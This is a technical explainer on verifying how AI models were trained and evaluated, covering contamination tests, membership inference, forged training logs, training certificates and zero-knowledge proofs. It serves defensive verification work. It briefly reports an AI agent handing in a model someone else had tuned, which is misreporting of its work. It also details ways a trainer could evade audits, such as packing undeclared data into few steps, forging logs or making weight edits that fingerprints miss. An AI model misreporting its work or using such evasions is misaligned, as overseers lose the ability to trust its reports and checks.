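Whether a test score is reliable depends mainly on whether the test data was excluded from training. If the trainer of the message-sorting model used all 500,000 ordered messages and also the 500 in the validation file, the claim that the ordered messages were used would be true, but the 92% score would be misleading. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks. The other, trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, averaged 53.27%.

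*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) estimates that a single copy of a mathematics test in the pretraining data lets a model reach a lower loss on that test than any amount of training on uncontaminated data would. Test scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies.

Checking that a model was not trained on other data can also matter for payment. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a public trust that would license training data to AI developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would have to verify that developers used only its data.

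### Traces of memorisation in checkpoints

A model fits the examples it has just trained on unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use this to check whether the trainer used the declared data in the declared order. The trainer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the verifier measures how much better the model does on a training example d than on validation examples that the trainer had to leave out:

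M(d, W) = average loss on validation examples − loss on d,

where W stands for the checkpoint's weights. The verifier then calculates how much this changed during stretch i of the training:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

For example, suppose the validation loss is 0.50 at two neighbouring checkpoints, while the loss on one message falls from 0.48 to 0.20. M rises from 0.02 to 0.30, so Δ is 0.28. Messages from the stretch between those checkpoints should usually show a larger rise than messages from other stretches.

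Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after it trained on that data. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of other language models, and it was clearer in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. The effect seems to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

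To test the declared order, the verifier samples examples from one stretch and counts how many have a Δ above the median for all the training data. If the declared order were false, about half would. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about one in 25,000.

A similar calculation limits how many examples the trainer could have skipped. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, of which 10% fall, by definition, in the lowest tenth of validation values of Δ. If the trainer skipped a share κ of a stretch, at least κ × 10% of the declared examples should also fall in that range. If only 2% do, then

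κ ≤ 2% / 10% = 20%.

In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit separated honest stretches from those in which the researchers had skipped as little as 5% of the data. The verifier can use high values to choose which stretches to replay, but a high value doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything. These tests use 1% of the examples and take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

The memorisation test is weak at detecting added data, because the verifier can't measure memorisation of examples it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of computer code to one stretch of web text, the test showed no difference. However, the weights had moved unusually far during that stretch, and replaying it revealed the addition. A trainer that adds a modest amount of data to a few stretches would escape both checks. The 500 validation messages, for example, would add only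 0.1% to the company's training data. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor.

### Disputes over whether an example was used

The company does know which messages the trainer had a motive to add. It could test whether the finished model has an unusually low loss on the validation file, a method known as membership inference. To convince a judge, it would also need the false positive rate, meaning how often the test would give a positive result for a trainer that had not used the file.

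*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish the false positive rate of such an attack on a large commercial model. That would require training new models without the disputed example, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computing. Comparing the example with text written after the model's training doesn't work either, because newer text differs in other ways, such as the events it mentions. The company that delegated the training is in a better position, since it supplied the data and can train a clean reference model for $10 to $23.

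*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests also frequently flag examples that merely resemble the training data. If a customer sent nearly the same complaint twice, and one went into the training file and the other into the validation file, an honest trainer could appear to have trained on the validation data.

A dishonest trainer can produce a training log that leaves out the disputed example. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, call such a log a proof of repudiation. For each step that used the example, the trainer draws 200 random batches without it and replaces the original batch in the log with the one whose gradient is closest. A verifier that replays the step gets almost the same weights and may attribute the difference to rounding.

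Kong and colleagues could produce valid logs of this kind for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and 87.8% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The method fails for unusual examples, because no combination of other examples has a similar effect on the weights.

Forged logs are convincing only if the verifier accepts large replay differences. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors from forged batches with the differences between honest replays. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference for most number formats, and at least 100 times for bfloat16, a two-byte format common in training. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect, and in bfloat16 the error could be as small as an honest difference.

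The tolerance also has to suit the trainer's hardware. In an example from Suliman and colleagues, a verifier that sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸, the difference it sees on its own GPU, would reject an honest run from another type of GPU, which could differ by 10⁻⁶.

A trainer that has committed to its batches in advance can't replace them once a dispute begins. Choi and colleagues strengthen this protection by calculating the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples. The seed determines the order of the data, so removing one example gives a completely different order that no longer matches the traces of memorisation in the checkpoints.

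Planted examples provide evidence that is harder to dispute. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random detail to the data before the trainer receives it. Suppose the company plants one of 1,000 possible reference numbers, chosen at random, and accuses the trainer of using the data only if the model has its lowest loss on that number. The probability of a false accusation is then at most one in 1,000. The company can calculate this without a reference model trained without the data, because it made the random choice itself.

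The message-sorting model learns labels rather than message text, so the company would do better to plant random labels. It could add ten odd messages to the validation file and give each a random label from ten subjects. A model that had never trained on the file would match six or more of these labels about once in 7,000 times. Six or more matches would therefore be strong evidence that the trainer had used the file, but fewer would prove little, because the trainer might have removed the odd messages or the model might not have memorised them.

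In the same way, the company could plant examples in the training file to check whether the provider used it. *vTune* does this by altering less than 1% of a customer's fine-tuning data and sending the trained model a few queries. The method works even when the provider keeps the weights, but it can't show that the provider used no other data.

### How Training Witnesses records the data

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address exclusion by recording the run as it happens. A program on the trainer's machine writes a certificate with an entry for every training step. Each entry contains:

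- fingerprints of the weights before and after the step
- hashes of the optimiser's memory before and after the step
- hashes of the batch
- the result of a replay, if the program selected that step.

The signed entries form a hash chain, and the program replaces its signing key after each entry. The state after one step must match the state before the next, so the trainer can't insert an unrecorded step between them.

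Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the fingerprint uses a projection, which reduces each row of weights to a few weighted sums. For example, projecting the row (3, 6, 9) onto the fixed direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) gives 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Changing any one weight changes this result, but adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second leaves it at 9. With l random directions, the projection can miss a change to a row only if the change alters at least l + 1 of that row's weights. The program hashes the results for all the rows into one value.

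The batch hashes let a verifier search for a piece of text without seeing the rest of the data. The program hashes every run of L consecutive tokens. Suppose L is 3 and a batch contains the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. A toy version of the hash reads each group as a three-digit number and takes the remainder after division by 97:

| Tokens | Number | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4 | 314 | 23 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 141 | 44 |
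| 4, 1, 5 | 415 | 27 |

A verifier looking for "1, 4, 1" calculates its hash, 44, and finds it in the certificate. With a large prime number instead of 97, two different texts rarely have the same hash.

These hashes describe the data the trainer declared, so the program also has to check that the trainer used that data. It replays about 1% of the steps, choosing them at random only after it has recorded the batch and the weights. It replays them on the trainer's own hardware during the run, which avoids most of the rounding problems that arise when a verifier uses different GPUs. The replayed step must give the same weight fingerprint and exactly the same optimiser memory as the original. The program also compares one randomly chosen weight.

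A search of the certificate will find any test questions the trainer declares. If the trainer uses test questions but leaves them out of the declared batch, each affected step has a 1% chance of being replayed and exposed. The trainer can't keep restarting the run until it avoids detection, because the verifier issues a one-time number for each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

### Tests and costs

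Liu and Sharma tested the system by adding, removing and replacing training sequences. Replaying only 1% of steps, it almost always caught changes as large as those that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour. The measured detection rates closely matched the theoretical chance of catching at least one of k altered steps, 1 − 0.99ᵏ. In the same comparison, the memorisation method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions.

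The researchers spread the altered sequences evenly through the run, which makes them easier to detect than the same number concentrated in a few steps.

They measured the costs on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, trained on two GPUs, the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory as ordinary training. It limits the extra GPU memory by copying the optimiser's memory to the host computer and, when it needs the old weights for a replay, subtracting the latest update from the new ones. The time ratio of 1.19 comes from a favourable setting, because GPUs that share a model spend part of their time exchanging data, and the system can do the copying during that time. If the same ratio held for the message-sorting job, the certificate would add about one GPU-hour.

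The verifier does far less work. It reads the certificate from start to finish, checks the signatures and links, and needs the same small amount of memory however long the run was.

### What the certificate depends on

The program that writes the certificate has its signing keys hidden inside it and runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscated the program, scrambling it to make it hard to understand or modify. If the trainer extracted the keys anyway, it could sign a certificate for a run that never happened, and every check would pass.

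Liu and Sharma have little evidence that the trainer can't reverse-engineer the program and forge a certificate. They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to try, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit and do not claim that the obfuscation is completely secure. Their mathematical proof assumes that cryptography guarantees the program ran correctly, which is a stronger arrangement than the obfuscated version they used in the speed tests.

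The proof is also much weaker against direct changes to the weights than against undeclared data. Undeclared data change AdamW's memory, which each replay compares in full, so they face the 1% chance of detection per step. A trainer could leave that memory unchanged and edit the weights in a way that the projection misses. Suppose the projection keeps 41 sums for each row of 4,096 weights. Editing 42 weights could then evade it, and the chance that a replay happens and compares one of those 42 weights, out of 8 billion, is about one in 19 billion.

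It may be hard to achieve anything useful with such an edit. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's output on chosen texts while keeping the projection the same, but the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of attack on a small model.

The trainer could also hide test questions in the training program. To limit this, the system converts each update step into a self-contained program, measures its size and records its hash. The trainer could also hide test questions in the starting weights, and the certificate doesn't cover how the trainer obtained them. In the running example, their hash shows that they are the weights of the public base model.

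How much a verifier can learn from the certificate depends on the data it has. A verifier with only the final weights and the starting state can confirm that the weights came from the recorded run and search the recorded batches for any text it already has, but it can't confirm what the rest of the training data were. An auditor in this position can check whether a public test appeared word for word, but can't rule out all unwanted data.

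Such a search misses reworded test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that these are widespread in the training data of the open Olmo models. A trainer might also construct harmless-looking examples that push the weights in a direction it chooses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that detecting data designed to fool partial replay still needs research.

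### Was the test set in the training data?

For the message-sorting model, the check has to cover two sets of messages. The trainer never had the held-out set, so those messages could have reached the model only through the company's own training file, which the company can search before it places the order. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open language models, describes searching its datasets for any run of eight tokens that also appears in a benchmark, then extending each match to measure the overlap. It reports matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset.

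The trainer had the validation file. If the trainer used Training Witnesses, the company could compare the hashes of every recorded batch with those of the training file it supplied. Any other text, even a reworded validation message, would fail to match, because the company knows exactly what should be there. The company should keep the certificate private, since anyone who guessed the wording of a customer's message could use the certificate to confirm the guess.

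The trainer could still use the validation messages without declaring them. Its chance of getting caught depends on how it spreads them over the 10,000 steps, each of which processes 150 messages.

| Undeclared use of the 500 validation messages | Altered steps | Chance of detection with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| All of them once, packed into as few steps as possible | 4 | 4% |
| All of them three times, packed in the same way | 10 | 10% |
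| All of them once, one message per step | 500 | 99.3% |

A trainer that understood the system would pack the messages together. To catch ten altered steps 95% of the time, the program would have to replay about 26% of all steps, taking about 1.3 GPU-hours. That is affordable for this job, but replaying a quarter of a $10 million training run would cost $2.5 million.

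## Cryptographic proofs of a reported score

If the provider of the message-sorting model keeps the weights secret, the company can't run the test itself, and the provider could swap in a better model to answer the test messages.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that a statement is true, such as "the model with this commitment sorts 460 of these 500 messages correctly". Besides being complete and sound, the proof reveals nothing to the verifier about the weights except what follows from the statement itself.

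### The sum-check protocol

A neural network's calculations consist mostly of long sums. The sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) describe the protocol as an exchange in which the trainer sends short polynomials and the verifier replies with random numbers.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. With the prime 17, for example, 26 becomes 9. Suppose the trainer has the numbers 3, 3, 4 and 6 and claims that their sum is 16. It gives each number a position (x, y), where x and y are 0 or 1, and finds a polynomial with the right value at each position:

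g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3,

so g(0,0) = 3, g(0,1) = 3, g(1,0) = 4 and g(1,1) = 6. Unlike the list, the polynomial also has values at other points, such as g(5,3), and the verifier uses one of these as a test.

1. The trainer adds up g over both values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 4X + 6.
2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 10, add up to 16. It then picks a random number, 5, and calculates 4 × 5 + 6 = 26, or 9.
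3. The trainer now has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 9. It sends g(5,Y), which is 10Y + 8.
4. The verifier checks that 8 and 18 add up to 26, or 9. It picks another random number, 3, and gets 38, or 4.
5. The verifier calculates g(5,3) itself. The answer is 30 + 5 + 3 = 38, or 4, so it accepts the claim.

Now suppose the trainer claims that the sum is 10. It can't send 4X + 6, because the first check would fail, so it sends 15X + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 4. Two different straight lines have the same value at no more than one point, and these two meet only at 0. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 13 instead of 9, and the trainer has to defend another false claim in the next round. It escapes only if one of the two random numbers happens to be the point where its false line meets the true one. The general limit is

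Pr[a false claim passes] ≤ rounds × degree / p,

where the degree is the highest power of any one variable and p is the prime. In the example this is 2 × 1 / 17, or about 12%.

Real systems use much larger primes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a language model's score using a prime of about 2²⁵⁵. Checking its longest sum takes 23 rounds with polynomials of degree 4, so the chance that a false claim passes is below 92 in 2²⁵⁵, which is negligible. The sum has about 8 million terms, but the verifier checks only 23 short messages and one final value.

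The trainer and verifier don't have to be online at the same time. Because the verifier sends only random numbers, the trainer can calculate each one as a hash of everything it has sent so far, then publish the whole exchange as a proof that anyone can check. A dishonest trainer can defeat a sampled audit by retrying until the random numbers favor it, but retrying is useless here because each try has such a small chance of success.

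### From sums to a neural network

Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a sum of products. For example, the row (2, 3) times the column (4, 5) is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, which is 6 modulo 17. The polynomial 2 + b equals the row's entries at b = 0 and b = 1, and 4 + b equals the column's. The trainer sends the product of the two polynomials, b² + 6b + 8, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6 modulo 17. If the verifier then picks b = 3, the product is 35, which is 1 modulo 17. The trainer then has to justify two smaller claims, that the row's polynomial equals 5 at b = 3 and that the column's equals 7.

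For whole matrices, with Y = XW, Liang and colleagues apply sum-check to

Y(u, v) = Σ X(u, b) W(b, v), summed over b,

where u and v are random points. The value Y(u, v) depends on every entry of Y, so one sum-check covers the whole matrix. Multiplying a 512 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 17 billion arithmetic operations. The sum-check for it has 12 rounds, and in each round the trainer sends three numbers.

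The proof starts from the score and works backwards through the network. Each sum-check replaces a claim about a layer's output with one claim about its input and one about its weights. That input is the previous layer's output, so the trainer repeats the procedure until the input is the test messages, which the verifier already has.

Claims about weights are harder to check because the verifier can't see the weights. Liang and colleagues use a polynomial commitment, which lets the trainer prove the committed polynomial's value at a chosen point, whereas checking an ordinary hash requires the whole file. They arrange the weights in rows and commit to each row separately. Adding the commitments to two rows gives a valid commitment to the sum of the rows, so the verifier can calculate the commitment to any linear combination of rows without seeing the rows themselves. The trainer then proves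 that this combination gives the claimed value.

Networks also contain functions that aren't sums of products, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The trainer proves these with a public table of allowed inputs and outputs. Suppose the table contains the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Adding ten times the output to the input turns each pair into a single number: −1, 0, 11 and 22. If the network applied ReLU to −1, 2 and 2, the trainer shows that

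1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) + 1/(β + 22) = 1/(β − 1) + 2/(β + 22)

at a random β. The left side has one term for each use of ReLU, and the right side counts how often each table entry occurs. If the trainer had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the left side would contain 1/(β + 9), which no table entry can match. In the real system, the verifier also picks the multiplier at random instead of using ten.

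A single lookup table for softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, would be enormous. Liang and colleagues instead split each input into digits, look up the exponential of each digit's contribution in a small table, and multiply the results, which works because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. Softmax still accounts for 56–64% of the proving time in their four main tests.

Sum-check alone would reveal too much. In the first example, the verifier learns from the message 4X + 6 that the first two numbers add up to 6. Researchers make the protocol zero-knowledge by combining it with commitments, according to ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise such proofs. Liang and colleagues add a random mask to each message and a random number to each row's commitment, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the weights.

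### Why the weights become whole numbers

Networks normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after almost every operation, and a proof would have to cover each rounding. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that simulating floating-point arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Provers therefore convert the model's numbers to integers first. With a scale of 1,000, for instance, a weight of 0.7313 becomes 731.

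The prime has to be large enough to keep these whole numbers distinct. Modulo 17, 460 and 1 are the same number, so a model with one correct answer could pass for a model with 460. The same error could occur in any sum inside the network. Liang and colleagues avoid it by using a very large prime, while systems that use smaller primes for speed have to prove that no value is too large for the prime.

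Converting the model can change its answers. Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models and found that rounding the intermediate results did more harm than rounding the weights. The lookup tables could do even more harm than rounding. In several large models, most of the damage came from one table of inverse square roots, and making that table more precise brought performance back close to the original level.

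### The first proofs of accuracy

In *zkCNN*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) used sum-check to prove the output of VGG16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters. Making a proof for one image took 88.3 seconds and checking it took 59.3 milliseconds. They could also prove the model's accuracy, but only on 20 images. If a model gets 18 of 20 right, its true accuracy could be from about 68% to 99%, so even a valid proof is weak evidence of how good the model is.

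In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that would work for any model. Their software converts a model from a standard file format into a list of constraints. The provider runs the model on the test set as usual, makes a separate proof for each answer, and publishes the proofs together. Every proof contains the same hash of the secret weights, which shows that one model produced all the answers.

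| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| Image generator | 1.1 million | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

A language model needs one such proof for every token it generates. Proving 500 one-token labels from nanoGPT would take 16 days, and the message-sorting model is 32,000 times larger. The file the provider needs to make the proofs was 219 GB for nanoGPT, and South and colleagues found that memory was the main limit on model size.

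Publishing the separate proofs also reveals every answer the model gave, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The provider can avoid this with one more proof, which checks all the others and reveals only the final accuracy. But the separate answers let an outsider look for problems that the final accuracy does not show, such as poor results for one group of people.

### zkLLMPoT: commit, challenge, prove

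In October 2026, Liang and colleagues applied these methods to language models with billions of parameters. For the message-sorting model, their protocol would run as follows:

1. The company chooses what to measure and which results it will accept. The provider turns the model's architecture and this measure into a fixed list of constraints.
2. The provider commits to the weights.
3. The company chooses the test messages and sends them to the provider. It waits until this point so that the provider can't fit the model to them.
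4. The provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate results of each layer and reports the score.
5. The provider proves each layer, from the score back to the messages.
6. The company checks every proof and also checks that the claims link up, so that each layer's input is the output of the one before it. It recalculates the lookup tables itself, because a provider that could choose the tables could change the model.
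7. The company accepts the model if all the checks pass and the score is in the agreed range.

The standard measure is the loss on the test text. The company could use another measure, and the paper describes versions for fairness, safety and memorisation, but none of them counts correct labels. To prove 460 correct answers, the provider would also have to show that the correct label got the highest score on 460 messages. This should add little to the proving time, since the last layer, which produces the scores, accounts for at most 1.5% of it.

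Liang and colleagues calculate that a false score has about a 1 in 2¹²⁷ chance of passing. Nearly all of this is the chance that someone breaks the commitment, which is secure only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard, a standard assumption in cryptography. The sum-checks and table lookups contribute less than 1 in 2²⁰⁹.

The table gives the costs for one input of 512 tokens on an A100 GPU.

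| Model | Commit to weights | Prove | Check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.423 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.428 s | 17.0 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.406 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.416 s | 19.9 MiB |

For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds and checking still takes less than half a second. The provider has to commit to the weights only once per model, which would take 17 to 19 minutes for the company's 8-billion-parameter model at the rates in the paper.

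### What the timings cover

These proving times are sums of separately timed operations rather than timings of a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of each model using made-up numbers in matrices of the right size instead of trained weights. They measured every size of matrix multiplication directly, but in the comparison of 14 models that includes the 13-billion-parameter one, they estimated the time for the non-linear functions from measurements at other sizes. They had the GPU to themselves, and report that sharing it with other users could make the same job up to 70 times slower. The paper gives no proved score for a real trained model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses when its weights are converted to whole numbers.

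A complete proof may take longer than the sum of the separate measurements in *zkLLMPoT*. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on the whole of Llama-2-7B. Proving took 388.3 seconds and checking took 2.36 seconds. The proving time is three times the *zkLLMPoT* total, even though that total is for a model almost twice as large. Better methods or different test conditions may explain some of the difference, but some may come from work that the separate measurements leave out.

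Researchers have since proved complete runs of much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on a 4,096-token input in 92.5 seconds, using one recent GPU. This costs about 6.4 cents, so proving the model's answers to the company's 500 messages would cost less than a dollar. However, the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, and therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

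Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100 it proves about 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 tokens. Its standard proof covers one output token per window, which would be enough for a one-token label. If each message filled a window, proving 500 messages would take about 77 minutes.

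Proving the score on the same 500 messages with zkLLMPoT would take up to 3.6 GPU-hours, assuming five messages fit into each input and the 13-billion-parameter timing is an upper limit. Training the model took only five GPU-hours, and the company could run the test itself in less than a minute if it had the weights. A proof is therefore worth computing only when the provider keeps the weights or many outsiders need to check the same score.

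### What a valid proof leaves open

Although its title calls it a proof of training, *zkLLMPoT* proves the model's score and nothing about how the provider made the model. The computation it needs therefore doesn't depend on the number of training steps, whereas proofs of the gradient steps, which the next section covers, need more computation as the run gets longer. When the agent Kimi K2.5 handed in a model that someone else had tuned, it could have given a valid proof of that model's score.

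The proof is also only as useful as the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider that knows the test in advance can build a model that passes with a valid proof and still does badly on fresh data. The paper also proves guarantees for a test that the company draws at random after the provider has committed to the model. Suppose the company wants an error rate of at most t and accepts the model if its measured error on n test messages is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of rejecting a model whose true error is at most t is no more than 2 × exp(−2nδ²). The same bound applies to the probability of accepting a model whose true error is above t + 2δ.

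With 10,000 messages and a margin of two points, both probabilities are below one in 1,000. A company that wants 92% accuracy would accept any model that scores at least 90%, and could then be confident that the model's true accuracy is at least 88%. Halving the margin to one point would take 40,000 messages. Even the 10,000-message test would need about 42 hours of labelling and about 73 GPU-hours of proving, at zkLLMPoT's speed for a 13-billion-parameter model.

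The company can't reuse those messages to test the next model, because the provider has to see them to make the proof. The company could keep the labels to itself by asking for proofs of the model's answers and counting the correct ones itself, but the provider could still label the messages on its own. The provider would also see any names and account details in the messages.

Finally, the proof covers the whole-number version of the model, while the provider may answer customers with the original. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token at only 86.3% of positions in a test text. The effect on benchmark scores can be much smaller. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A difference of that size could still decide whether the message-sorting model passes.

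A provider that promises to use the proved model could still switch to a cheaper one later. Proving every answer would prevent this, but in Solberg's system a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as calculating the answer. South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and that customers then demand proofs for a random selection of answers. If the provider replaced a 92% accurate model with a 78% accurate one, the two would disagree on at least 14% of messages. The provider can't prove an answer that the committed model doesn't give, so demanding proofs for 20 random answers would expose the switch at least 95% of the time.

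Rounding could make an honest provider fail the same check. If the original and the whole-number version gave different labels to 2% of messages, 20 challenges would include at least one such message about a third of the time. The company can allow for a few mismatches, or it can require the provider to answer customers with the whole-number version, as Solberg's system does.

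## Cryptographic proofs of a whole training run

A proof of training makes a stronger claim than a proof of a score: that the committed weights came from running a stated algorithm on committed data. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write it formally. Given a commitment C_M to the model and a commitment C_D to the data, the trainer proves that it knows a model M and a dataset D for which

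C_M = Com(M; r), C_D = Com(D; ρ) and M = Train(D),

where Com is the commitment function, r and ρ are the random numbers mixed into the commitments, and Train is the public training algorithm with its settings. The verifier learns neither M nor D. For a neural network, Train also needs the starting weights and a random seed.

Such a proof would settle most of the message-sorting company's doubts about the process. The company supplied the training file, so it can recompute C_D once the trainer discloses ρ. A valid proof would then rule out skipped steps and any use of the 500 validation messages. Replaying 1% of the steps, by contrast, would almost always miss those messages if the trainer had packed them into four steps.

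### What the proof of one step must cover

Suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts y as wx, and has the loss (wx − y)². The weight is currently 3, the learning rate is 0.25, and the next example is x = 2, y = 5.

| Part of the step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | Prediction 3 × 2 = 6, error 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Gradient | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| Update | New weight 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 |

The proof has to cover every line and show that this example is the one the agreed data order assigns to this step. If the proof left out the gradient, the trainer could insert any number. A false gradient of −4, for instance, would give a new weight of 4 instead of 2.

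The forward pass multiplies a layer's input X by its weights W. Calculating the gradients takes two more multiplications of the same size. If G is the gradient for the layer's output, XᵀG gives the gradient for the weights and GWᵀ passes the error back to the previous layer (ᵀ means swapping rows and columns). A training step therefore has about three times as many matrix multiplications to prove as a single answer does, most of them by sum-check. The trainer must also prove that it correctly computed the slopes of the non-linear functions and, with AdamW, a square root and a division for every weight it updates.

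LoRA reduces this work because the frozen weights need no gradients or updates of their own. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used LoRA in *zkLoRA*, later published as VeriLoRA, the first system to prove all three parts of a step for language models with billions of parameters. The system adds trainable weights to only one matrix in each layer, and its update uses only additions and multiplications, so it is simpler than the company's job in both respects.

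### Folding many steps into one proof

Proving each step separately soon becomes unwieldy. For Llama-2 7B, the commitments for one step of zkLoRA take up 183 MB, and the verifier needs 2.2 seconds to check the proof. For 10,000 steps, that comes to 1.8 TB of commitments and more than six hours of verification.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a system called Kaizen. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a later proof can cover it. After step t, the trainer proves two things together:

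- it has a valid proof that the first t − 1 steps lead to the weights with commitment Cₜ₋₁
- step t leads from those weights to the weights with commitment Cₜ.

The last proof in the series covers the whole run. It is 1.63 MB, and the verifier checks it in 130 milliseconds, whether the run had ten steps or 10,000. The trainer doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance, but it still has to prove every step, so folding saves work only for the verifier.

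*zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) combines proofs differently, letting the trainer prove many layers and steps together once training is over. This is possible because all the intermediate values exist by then, even though training had to compute them in order.

### What the existing systems cost

In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues published one of the early practical systems for proving a training run cryptographically. It handles logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Policharla, a member of the team, gives regulation such as the EU AI Act as a motive in a 2024 summary, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. Other systems prove the training of neural networks. The table includes *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), with overheads as listed by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

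| System | Model and batch | Time to prove one step | Proof size and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 8 layers, 10 million parameters, 64 examples | Under 1 s | Under 20 kB per step in an earlier test with 200 million parameters |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million parameters, 16 images | 15 min | 1.63 MB and 0.13 s for the whole run |
| zkLoRA | LoRA on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, 1 example | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments and 1.9–3.7 s per step |
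| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA with 2,048 tokens | 17–31 s on two to four GPUs | Under 0.2 s to check |

In the earlier zkDL test, proving took under a minute per step for that larger model, according to an announcement by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023).

Kaizen takes at least 900 times as long per step as zkDL for a model with the same number of parameters, but the comparison is unfair to Kaizen. Its model, VGG-11, applies each weight at many positions in an image, so it requires more computation than its parameter count suggests. Kaizen's time also includes folding each new proof into the last.

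At 15 minutes a step, proving 10,000 steps with Kaizen would take 104 days for a model with 1/800 as many parameters as the message-sorting model. Proving 10,000 steps with zkDL would take less than three hours.

Among the language models, Llama-2 7B is the closest match to the company's model. Committing takes 232 seconds per step and proving takes 122 to 249 seconds, so 10,000 steps would need roughly 1,000 to 1,300 hours on one GPU. At the running example's prices, proving a job that costs $10 to $23 would cost about $1,900 to $6,100. Each of those steps trains on a single example, whereas the company's steps use 150 messages. The trainer could save part of the cost by packing many short messages into one input. Xia and colleagues found that the work of opening the commitments to the frozen weights hardly changes between inputs of 64 and 2,048 tokens, although the work on intermediate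 values grows.

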